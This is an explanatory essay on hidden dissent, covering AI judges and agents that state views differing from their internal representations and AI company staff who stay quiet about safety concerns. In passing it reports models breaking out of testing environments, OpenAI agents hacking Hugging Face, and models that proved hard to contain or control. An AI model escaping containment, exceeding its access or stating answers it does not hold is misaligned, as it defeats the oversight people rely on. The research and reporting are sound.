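An AI judge's score can depend on which peer comments it sees, but seeing other opinions doesn't always pull the judge towards them. Guerra and colleagues had six judges rate identical answers with and without comments from simulated peers. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the peers were right and lower ones when they were wrong, while GPT-4o and three other models tended to do the reverse. The analysis didn't track whether the rated answer agreed with the peers, so it can't separate conformity from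 other reactions.

### Do judges that give in change their minds?

A changed vote could reflect persuasion or hidden dissent. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of the original view inside the model. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the country where someone was born, a model may first have to work out the city. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. The four models tested switched to the wrong answer on 8 to 90 per cent of questions.

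As the model began its second answer, the researchers used a "Jacobian lens", which translates internal activity into words the model is close to producing. They checked whether the original intermediate step, such as the city, was among the top 100 candidates. When Qwen3.5-4B had given in, the original step appeared there 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated name did. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models, and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers hid each model's earlier answer from it, the difference was at least 25 points in all four.

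These models were still working out part of the correct answer while stating the group's. Ni and Zou don't call this a belief, since a model can represent something without believing it. When they artificially strengthened the original step in the two Qwen models, the original answer came back in 41 and 19 per cent of cases, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated name instead. They chose the most effective strength after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works.

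*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion among AI agents hid agreement with a false answer rather than dissent from it. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while three of them kept repeating the false answer. The other agents gave that answer in 52 per cent of private checks but endorsed it in only 20 per cent of their public messages.

The results may differ because Ni and Zou applied pressure through a unanimous majority, whereas Huang and colleagues used a persistent minority. In human groups, persistent minorities tend to shift private judgement more than public behaviour. In either case, a developer who reads only the transcript would misjudge what the agents would answer in private.

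### Debating before voting

Debate could still be worth the risk if judges with good arguments win the others over. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled when this happens. Suppose that nearly everyone in a group is wrong. Let *c* be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the chance that it then adopts that answer privately too. Let γ be the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents to the right answer. The correct minority grows only if

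(1 − c)γ > ca

The left side is the gain from dissent that agents voice, and the right side is the loss from agents who conform and then adopt the wrong answer. Rearranging gives a critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so discussion can correct the group only if dissenters hide their view less than about 55 per cent of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this on tasks with right answers. They split the evidence among the agents and asked each for a public and a private answer in every round. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its critical rate, the less it tended to gain from discussion compared with an initial vote. The pattern was clear on three sets of tasks and unclear on a fourth. Agents withheld less when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and more when told that the team valued agreement.

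When the researchers forced every dissenter to state the majority's answer, the gain almost disappeared. Making every dissenter speak up helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

Results from AI judges are mixed but mostly unfavourable to debate. Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge's preference changed when two answers swapped places. They combined the separate verdicts of three models in each of two panels, and both panels were slightly more consistent than their best member. Debate among copies of one small model raised its inconsistency from 13 to 33 per cent on easy comparisons. Debate also made a larger model less consistent on easy comparisons, but more consistent on hard ones. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) likewise reports that judges' biases grew in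 the first round of debate and showed little sign of shrinking later.

On the other side, *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found that in 19 of 21 settings, models judging cultural questions were more accurate after debating with another model. It compared debate with a single model working alone, so debate may be no better than several independent votes.

### Errors that judges share before any contact

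A panel can be unanimous and wrong even if no judge has seen another's vote. Three checks on the same judge help to distinguish the possible causes:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Alone, beforehand | In the panel | In private, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dissent | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Persuasion | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shared error | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority label from 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

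effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Agreement was therefore a poor guide to accuracy. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent, but the comparison favours people because the same pool of people supplied the correct answers.

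Other tests found the same problem, though they differ on its size. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28 per cent of comparisons where the evidence didn't support that conclusion. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of real experiments, and two judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the outcomes.

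Choosing judges from different companies helps, but such judges can still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. The choice of judges also affects results in another way. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that including one judge from the same family as a competing model changed 18.5 per cent of results, compared with a balanced panel.

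Both problems appeared in Hu and Qu's experiment. Before the judges saw their peers' message, the panel wrongly flagged 21.6 per cent of harmless items, whereas independent errors would have produced 8.6 per cent. The message raised the figure to 100 per cent. Keeping the judges apart would have prevented that increase but not the original errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend looking for such errors by testing judges on a small set of trusted examples, for which someone outside the panel has to supply the right answers.

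## Do AI company staff hide safety concerns from one another?

The staff who decide whether to release a model share offices and chat channels, so they have a much better chance than a lone rater of learning what their colleagues think. They also have more to lose by objecting, including company equity they forfeit if they leave too early.

### Three explanations for silence

Suppose a company plans to release a model, and none of the 200 people who worked on its safety raises an objection. Perhaps most privately think the model is unsafe but each believes the others are satisfied, which is pluralistic ignorance. Perhaps they know that most colleagues share their concern but fear the consequences of objecting. Or perhaps they disagree about the risk, and most think the release is fine.

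| Explanation | What worried staff believe about colleagues | If everyone learned the others' true views | If the company reliably protected objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They misjudge one another | Few share my concern | Many more would object | Some would still hold back, to avoid standing alone |
| They fear the cost | Most share my concern | Little would change | Many more would object |
| They really disagree | Only some share my concern, which is true | Little would change | A minority at most would object |

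More than one explanation can apply at the same company. A new employee may stay quiet because she misjudges what her colleagues think, while a senior employee may know their views and stay quiet until his shares vest.

Whether staff hide a concern can also depend on what the concern is. An employee might believe that AI could one day kill everyone, that next month's model isn't ready, or that the company should stop training new models. Someone can talk freely about the first and still keep quiet about the second. Most public statements by staff in 2026 were about the long-term danger or the speed of development, while a release decision depends on the faults of a particular model.

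### The July statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this kind of work.

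Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that the statement had 1,134 signatories when it launched on 28 July. The total later reached 1,171. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google's vice president for AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

An employee who signs a letter that the chief executive has signed isn't dissenting. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might even have signed because the chief executive did. That would also be preference falsification, with the employee hiding doubt because concern was the expected view. The request was also mild. Stan notes that the signatories didn't ask anyone to pause or slow AI at the time, only to make sure that doing so would be possible later.

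Some signatories went further in personal comments, 76 of which appear on the statement's website. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow it down. He wrote this under his own name while working for one of the companies in the race, so at least some staff felt able to express strong concern publicly.

The number of signatures can't show how common that concern is. In a company of 2,000 people, 300 signatures could come from nearly everyone who agrees or from a small part of a majority that mostly stayed silent. The count leaves out people who never saw the letter, disliked its wording or avoid petitions, as well as those who thought it was wrong. The total grew by only 37 after launch day, so publication didn't prompt many more public signatures, although the organisers may have stopped collecting names.

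John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing the statement that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Two researchers may each correctly guess that the other is worried. But if neither knows that the other has guessed this, each may still expect no one to join them if they speak up. A public list of names helps because everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too.

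A group can lack common knowledge even if every member judges the others' views accurately, so Schulman's remark doesn't imply that staff had been wrong about their colleagues.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Stanciuc notes that he did not call the companies' safety work fake.

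If Coxon is right, these researchers resemble the stuck group in Duffy and Lafky's game, where nobody gains by stopping alone. They already know what their colleagues think, so they would learn nothing new from a survey that revealed everyone's private views.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI. Unlike the departing colleague in the threshold example, Coxon gave up equity by leaving, so his concern is harder to dismiss as a pose.

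He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. But he worried that companies under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His resignation is therefore evidence that the race alarmed him, not that staff were hiding a fault they had found.

Some colleagues agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) counted two current Anthropic employees who had replied in agreement.

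Hubinger added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best, even though it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. He and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, but only one of them left. A colleague who heard both and kept working wouldn't necessarily be hiding safety concerns.

The most useful evidence about what staff had known comes from internal messages. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays a New York Times report on an Anthropic group chat. One employee wrote that Coxon's warning was what staff had "all been saying", and that the only difference was that it was now public. Another welcomed his decision to take the discussion outside the company.

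People who have been telling one another about a concern know they aren't alone in having it. The messages are therefore evidence against pluralistic ignorance at Anthropic, at least among the people in that chat. They fit better with a group that speaks openly inside the company but holds back outside it, whether from fear, loyalty or a duty of confidentiality.

Two things weaken this evidence. "All" may have meant the members of one chat, and people who join a discussion about AI risk are probably more worried about it than the rest of the company. The employee also wrote after Coxon's posts had drawn a great deal of attention, when it was easy to claim that everyone had long agreed. Messages from before the resignation would be better evidence of what staff thought and told one another at the time.

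Elsewhere, concerned staff were less open. According to Egypt Independent's account of the same report, about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described using encrypted chats and private dinners to organise ways to raise awareness of the risks. Since they already knew they agreed with one another, their secrecy suggests they feared the consequences of speaking openly. But organisers would probably invite only people they expected to be sympathetic, so the guests could know one another's views and still misjudge those of the hundreds of colleagues who weren't there.

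The burst of public concern looks like a preference cascade, but the order of events only partly supports this. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), a summary of a CNN story, reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted a few hours before Coxon. Clark wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

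Those words suggest that Clark's doubt was new and unsettled rather than long hidden. That summer, both companies announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems, which gave people good reason to change their minds. If many people became worried at about the same time, they might all speak up within weeks without having misrepresented their earlier views. To tell a cascade from a shared reaction to the news, a researcher would need to know what each speaker privately thought in the spring.

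Coxon also described a possible misjudgement between companies. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Bursztyn and Yang found that people tend to misjudge outsiders more than their own group, so staff at two rival companies might know their own colleagues' views well but overestimate how eager the other company's staff are to race. A statement signed by people at several companies could correct that mistake even if staff learned nothing new from it about their own colleagues.

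### Who can afford to object

Senior AI researchers have unusual protection if they speak out. Curi's Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that the most sought-after researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also let them post fairly freely on X, where several have criticised their employers' strategy.

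Some of this criticism may have worked. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that the company has a lot of internal debate but said that it ultimately based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology.

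This record shows that not everyone at these companies is too frightened to disagree, but it provides little evidence about people the company could easily replace. A junior evaluator who reads a famous colleague's criticism on X learns that someone else shares her concern, which makes pluralistic ignorance less likely, though she can't tell from it whether the company would treat her the same way if she spoke up.

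### The firings at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026). They had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

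Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang rejected this explanation. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers.

Their accounts differ. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a software company, and Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI fired him over the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Wang wrote that the reason in her case was access to an executive's email. She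 said she had once needed this access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for their opinions. It told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. According to the memo, the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

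The public accounts don't settle who is right. The three researchers had spoken out about safety and had also handled sensitive information, so an outsider can't infer the reason for the firings from who was fired.

Remaining staff may face the same difficulty. Those who believe OpenAI would conclude that they can keep criticising the company as long as they follow its rules on information, while those who believe their former colleagues would conclude that criticism itself has become dangerous. Staff who don't know whom to believe may avoid both criticism and contact with outside evaluators. Wang wrote that the message to staff was that "you could be next", and the three warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that the firings were having a chilling effect.

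That warning came from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a comparison of what staff said internally before and after the firings. It would need to cover meetings and written reviews as well as posts on X, because an employee might stop posting but keep objecting at work.

Fear of this kind can also create pluralistic ignorance where there was none. Suppose 30 worried employees know one another's views and all stop voicing them in October. Someone who joins in December hears no objections and may conclude that the whole team is satisfied. After enough turnover, most of the team could be privately worried and wrongly believe that the others are not.

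### Unnamed sources in November

Staff kept talking to reporters after the firings, many of them anonymously. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some tests.

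The sources described disagreement among staff rather than a shared hidden view. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People were also arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Staff were voicing these disagreements to one another, which supports the third explanation, at least on the question of what to do.

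OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

People may request anonymity because they fear punishment or because they want to discuss unreleased products that they have promised to keep secret. An employee could feel free to criticise a model in any meeting and still refuse to be named in an article about it. The number of sources, like the number of signatures in July, is a poor guide to staff opinion. Two dozen people could be most of the worried staff at two companies or one in a hundred of them, and staff who see no problem have little reason to call a reporter.

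Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. This second-order belief could be wrong. Amodei had signed the July statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. The executives may privately be as worried as their staff, or they may express worry in public but act differently when a release is at stake. Testing the employees' belief would require asking both groups the same questions about the same model.

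### A survey of people who stayed quiet

In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, published a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing company shares, as Mousicos reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026).

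The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", but headlines about the survey mentioned only safety. An engineer who doubted an accuracy figure used to sell a chatbot but said nothing would count towards the 82 per cent. So would someone who kept quiet once in ten years and raised every other concern.

Mousicos's article leads with these percentages rather than with how many people answered or how the agency found them. Without those details, the result can't be applied to staff at the leading developers. "AI workers" might mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. If the agency advertised a survey about staying silent, people who had done so would have been the most likely to answer. A marketing agency also benefits from a striking number, although that doesn't make the number false.

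Even a perfect sample wouldn't have distinguished between the explanations. The question covered only silence that felt risky, so it left out people who had said nothing because they were unsure or thought the matter trivial. It also combined fear of managers with fear of being the only objector. Someone who wrongly believed that all her colleagues disagreed with her would find it risky to speak, and she would give the same answer as someone who knew her colleagues agreed but feared her boss.

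The survey found that 72 per cent of respondents would personally support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. It would have been more useful if respondents had also estimated what share of their colleagues would support one. An average estimate of 20 per cent would have pointed to pluralistic ignorance, while one near 70 per cent would have pointed to fear.

### The case for real disagreement

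People who don't believe in a danger are unlikely to raise it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two prominent researchers who have both stated their views openly. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

Ordinary researchers seem to differ too. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses written answers from nearly 4,000 AI researchers and finds that most were not preoccupied with extinction. They wrote more about present-day problems in how people use AI, and malicious use was the top concern. But people answering an open question write what comes to mind first, so a researcher who writes about fraud may also think extinction is possible. The respondents were AI researchers in general, and staff at the leading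 companies may think differently.

Many employees may have non-attitudes about where AI is heading, meaning they hold no firm view. People can work on delivery drones without strong opinions about the future of delivery, and they can work on AI because the pay is good and their colleagues are pleasant. No taboo is needed to keep them from debating extinction over lunch, since most people don't try to settle deep disagreements with people they work with every day.

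Hiring and resignations would add to the effect. People who think a company is endangering the world often refuse to join it, and those who change their minds after joining may leave. This selection, like screening raters for agreement, produces a workforce that sincerely accepts what the company is doing. Coxon's resignation removed one worried person from any later survey of Anthropic staff, and the October firings removed three from OpenAI.

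Other employees may take the danger seriously and still want their company to keep developing AI. They may believe that a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead, or that a successful company can do more for safety than a bankrupt one. Someone who accepts either argument can describe AI as potentially catastrophic and also vote to release a model without falsifying either view.

This argument is stronger for the broad question of catastrophe than for particular releases. An engineer with no opinion about human extinction may still have a firm one about whether a test was long enough. The argument is also weaker for a company whose leaders say publicly that their technology could kill everyone, because staff there can hardly avoid the subject. If few of them seem concerned, the company may have driven out concerned people by ignoring them, or kept them out by hiring for "culture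 fit", even if nobody intended it.

That reply is hard to disprove, because a critic can always suppose a subtler form of pressure when the obvious forms don't turn up. Anyone who claims that staff hide dissent should therefore make a prediction that could turn out to be false. If a company's staff say much the same things in a confidential survey as in meetings, and correctly estimate one another's answers, the simplest conclusion is that they mean what they say.

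### What researchers think other researchers believe

No published survey appears to have asked staff at the leading AI companies to estimate their colleagues' private views on safety. The closest is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers process language. It asked them whether they agreed with a series of disputed statements, then asked them to predict what share of their peers would agree.

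The survey ran in May and June 2022. Of the 480 people who completed it, the analysis included the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of everyone who met that criterion. Respondents predicted their peers' answers by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20 per cent to 80–100 per cent, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints.

| Statement | Peers who agreed | Average prediction |
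|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | about 48% |
| Solving some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | between 31% and 38% |

The first row shows the largest gap in the survey. Researchers thought their field was evenly divided over scaling, but only about one in six believed the strong version of the scaling claim. They had apparently mistaken a vocal minority for the majority, as in Miller's account.

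But the average prediction of 47 per cent is also close to the 50 per cent that random guesses among the five ranges would have averaged. Michael and colleagues report that predictions on this question varied a great deal, which suggests that many respondents were uncertain rather than confidently wrong. This could also explain the third row, where the prediction is again near the middle.

The last row is better evidence of a shared mistake. Exactly half of the respondents thought linguistic structure would be necessary, so a cautious guess of 50% would have been right. Predictions were at least 12 points too low, so people must have had some reason to think the view was unpopular.

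Researchers seemed to know one another's views well on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. About 58 per cent agreed that the field should treat AGI as a significant priority, 57 per cent thought recent work was a significant step towards it, and researchers predicted similar splits. This is weak evidence against pluralistic ignorance on a subject close to safety, because people who guess about 50 per cent out of ignorance will look well informed whenever opinion is evenly split.

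The survey also found that 36 per cent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a less extreme wording, so the share with serious concerns was probably higher.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The 5 per cent of respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions were off by an average of 21 points, slightly more than any other group. An employee who is certain that everyone at the company agrees about a model may know no more than a colleague who is unsure.

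Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers who are critical of the field's standards may be less willing to say so in public, or that people see the vocal critics as unrepresentative. Only the first explanation involves researchers withholding their views. The survey measured respondents' private views and their beliefs about other researchers' views, but not what they said at conferences or in reviews.

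It is also a distant substitute for a survey of company staff, because almost three quarters of respondents worked in universities and only 22 per cent in industry. The two groups answered differently. For example, 82 per cent of academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 per cent of people in industry. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and opinions about scaling and AGI may have changed in the more than four years since.

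In a newer, similar study, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts estimated what share of the public would believe that digital minds existed ten years after the first one was created. They then predicted the median estimate of their own expert group. Specialists in AI research and policy predicted 53.9 per cent, while their group's actual median was 57.5. Philosophers, scientists and social scientists were 4.3 points too low and professional forecasters 6.5, but none of these errors could be distinguished from chance.

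These experts guessed their peers' opinions fairly well, but the question carried no obvious penalty for an unpopular answer. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe a week before its release has more reason to hide her opinion, and her colleagues have fewer honest signals to help them guess it.

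## How does staff silence affect safety decisions?

Silence becomes dangerous when a decision-maker counts it as agreement. Suppose the nine evaluators all privately doubt the draft that calls the new model safe, but none of them speaks up, and their manager writes "no objections" in the minutes. An executive who wasn't at the meeting reads the minutes and approves the release. A year later, another team finds similar faults in the next model and looks up how the company handled them before. Anyone on that team who has the same doubts now seems to be disagreeing with nine specialists.

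The more readily people would have spoken up, the more the manager should learn from a quiet meeting. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that most of the team consider the model unsafe. In a frank team, someone would object 90 per cent of the time if most members thought so, and 5 per cent of the time if they didn't, so silence should lower her estimate to about 4 per cent. In a guarded team, someone might object only 20 per cent of the time when most members were worried, so silence should lower her estimate only to about 27 per cent, even though the minutes would look the same.

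### The Columbia inquiry

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a case of staff silence in its 2003 report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. The engineers who assessed the strike wanted images of the wing in orbit. The board counted three requests, none of which produced any. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to managers.

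Foam had struck another shuttle in October 2002, and the review before the next flight accepted a rationale that it was safe to keep flying. The record of that decision made foam seem like a minor problem. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, wrote in an email that the rationale "was lousy then and still is", but the formal record did not include her opinion.

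The Columbia engineers told one another that they were worried, so pluralistic ignorance doesn't explain why the warning failed. The chain of command and the burden of proof mattered more. The board found that engineers had to show the shuttle was unsafe, and the images they couldn't get were their best chance of showing it. An inquiry into a disaster can't show how often similar silence does no harm, because nobody investigates safe landings in the same way.

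### Directors who misjudge one another

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argue that when a company performs badly, outside directors tend to underestimate how many fellow directors share their doubts about its strategy. They then say less in meetings, and the company keeps a strategy that much of its board may doubt. The study surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

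A board, like a release committee, is a small group with a formal duty to object. Outside directors depend less on the company for their living than employees do, so fear of dismissal is a weaker explanation for their silence. But a survey can't rule out other causes. For example, a confusing market could leave directors unsure of one another's views and also make them slow to change course.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review also describes a group called PEERS that was considering an unlawful act. When one board member finally objected, several others quickly agreed with her. The turmoil that followed began the group's collapse. Members had misjudged one another's views, but any who expected speaking up to cause trouble were right.

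Flattery and conformity can also mislead leaders. *Set up for a Fall* (2018) used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors from 2001 to 2007. It found that chief executives who received a lot of flattery and conforming opinions were less likely to change strategy when their company did badly. Further analyses suggested that this persistence could prolong the poor performance and make the chief executive's dismissal more likely.

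### Unwritten rules about speaking up

Some people stay quiet without feeling afraid or misjudging their colleagues. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies of taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who held back even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to examine how widely people held such beliefs.

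Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* summarises five of these beliefs, including that speaking up harms a person's career, that employees shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, and that they shouldn't raise a problem without solid data. Detert and Edmondson write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

The rule about solid data could be especially harmful in safety work, where an early warning is often only a suspicion that a test missed something. An evaluator who follows it might wait for proof even if she knows that her colleagues share her suspicion and trusts her manager not to punish her. A law against retaliation wouldn't change her behaviour, but she might speak up if her manager explicitly asked for half-formed doubts.

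### A staff survey as safety evidence

Staff opinion has also become formal evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, bases one of its main safety rulings primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. The ruling was on whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must explain how it has addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

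The survey asked whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. Five people said it would or already could. Anthropic contacted all five directly, so the answers could be traced to individuals, whether or not the respondents had expected this. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a fuller account of what became of the answers. It reviews a separate Anthropic report that relied on the same survey.

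| Answer | At first | After Anthropic contacted the five |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic reported the final result as 0 of 16. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic shouldn't have counted that person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

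The survey's lowest possible answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", did not distinguish someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent from someone who thought it was zero. The title and opening stated that staff answers would help decide whether the model needed Anthropic's stricter safety level, and the survey included a table of questions about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that made the model look less capable.

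METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. Anthropic also chose to prepare a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold, so less depended on the survey than its role in the ruling suggests.

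### How selective follow-up can produce agreement

Questioning only the people who gave a particular answer can shift a result even if every conversation is honest. Suppose one in five answers, high or low, is a misunderstanding that a conversation would reverse. If Anthropic had contacted all 16 people, one of the five high answers would have become low and about two of the 11 low answers would have become high, leaving about six high answers. Contacting only the five would have left four, because that procedure can remove high answers but cannot add any.

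Pressure could lower it further. An employee who hears from the people running the survey may infer that she gave an unwelcome answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure", but this isn't evidence that either occurred. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to expect that they put strong pressure on anyone.

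Anthropic had a good reason to contact these people, because several had given seemingly conflicting answers. Some had said the model could replace a researcher but was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, and others had reported very small gains from using it. The question was also easy to misread because it combined a job level, a deadline, imagined improvements and a probability. Contacting a few of the 11 as well would have shown whether misunderstandings went both ways.

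The card gives the original answers, so outsiders can criticise the process. But its summary of the ruling says that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. The risk report that METR reviewed likewise said that no participant thought the model met the threshold. As with the evaluators' minutes, someone who read only these statements would not learn that nearly a third of the respondents had first said otherwise.

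Anthropic handled a similar survey differently for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it announced in April. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its tools. Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would lower these numbers, as one had before, but didn't hold one, so the high answers stayed in the record.

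This time the ruling rested mainly on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy. The officer drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. This approach avoids selective follow-up, but doubts that employees don't voice in those conversations can't influence the judgement.

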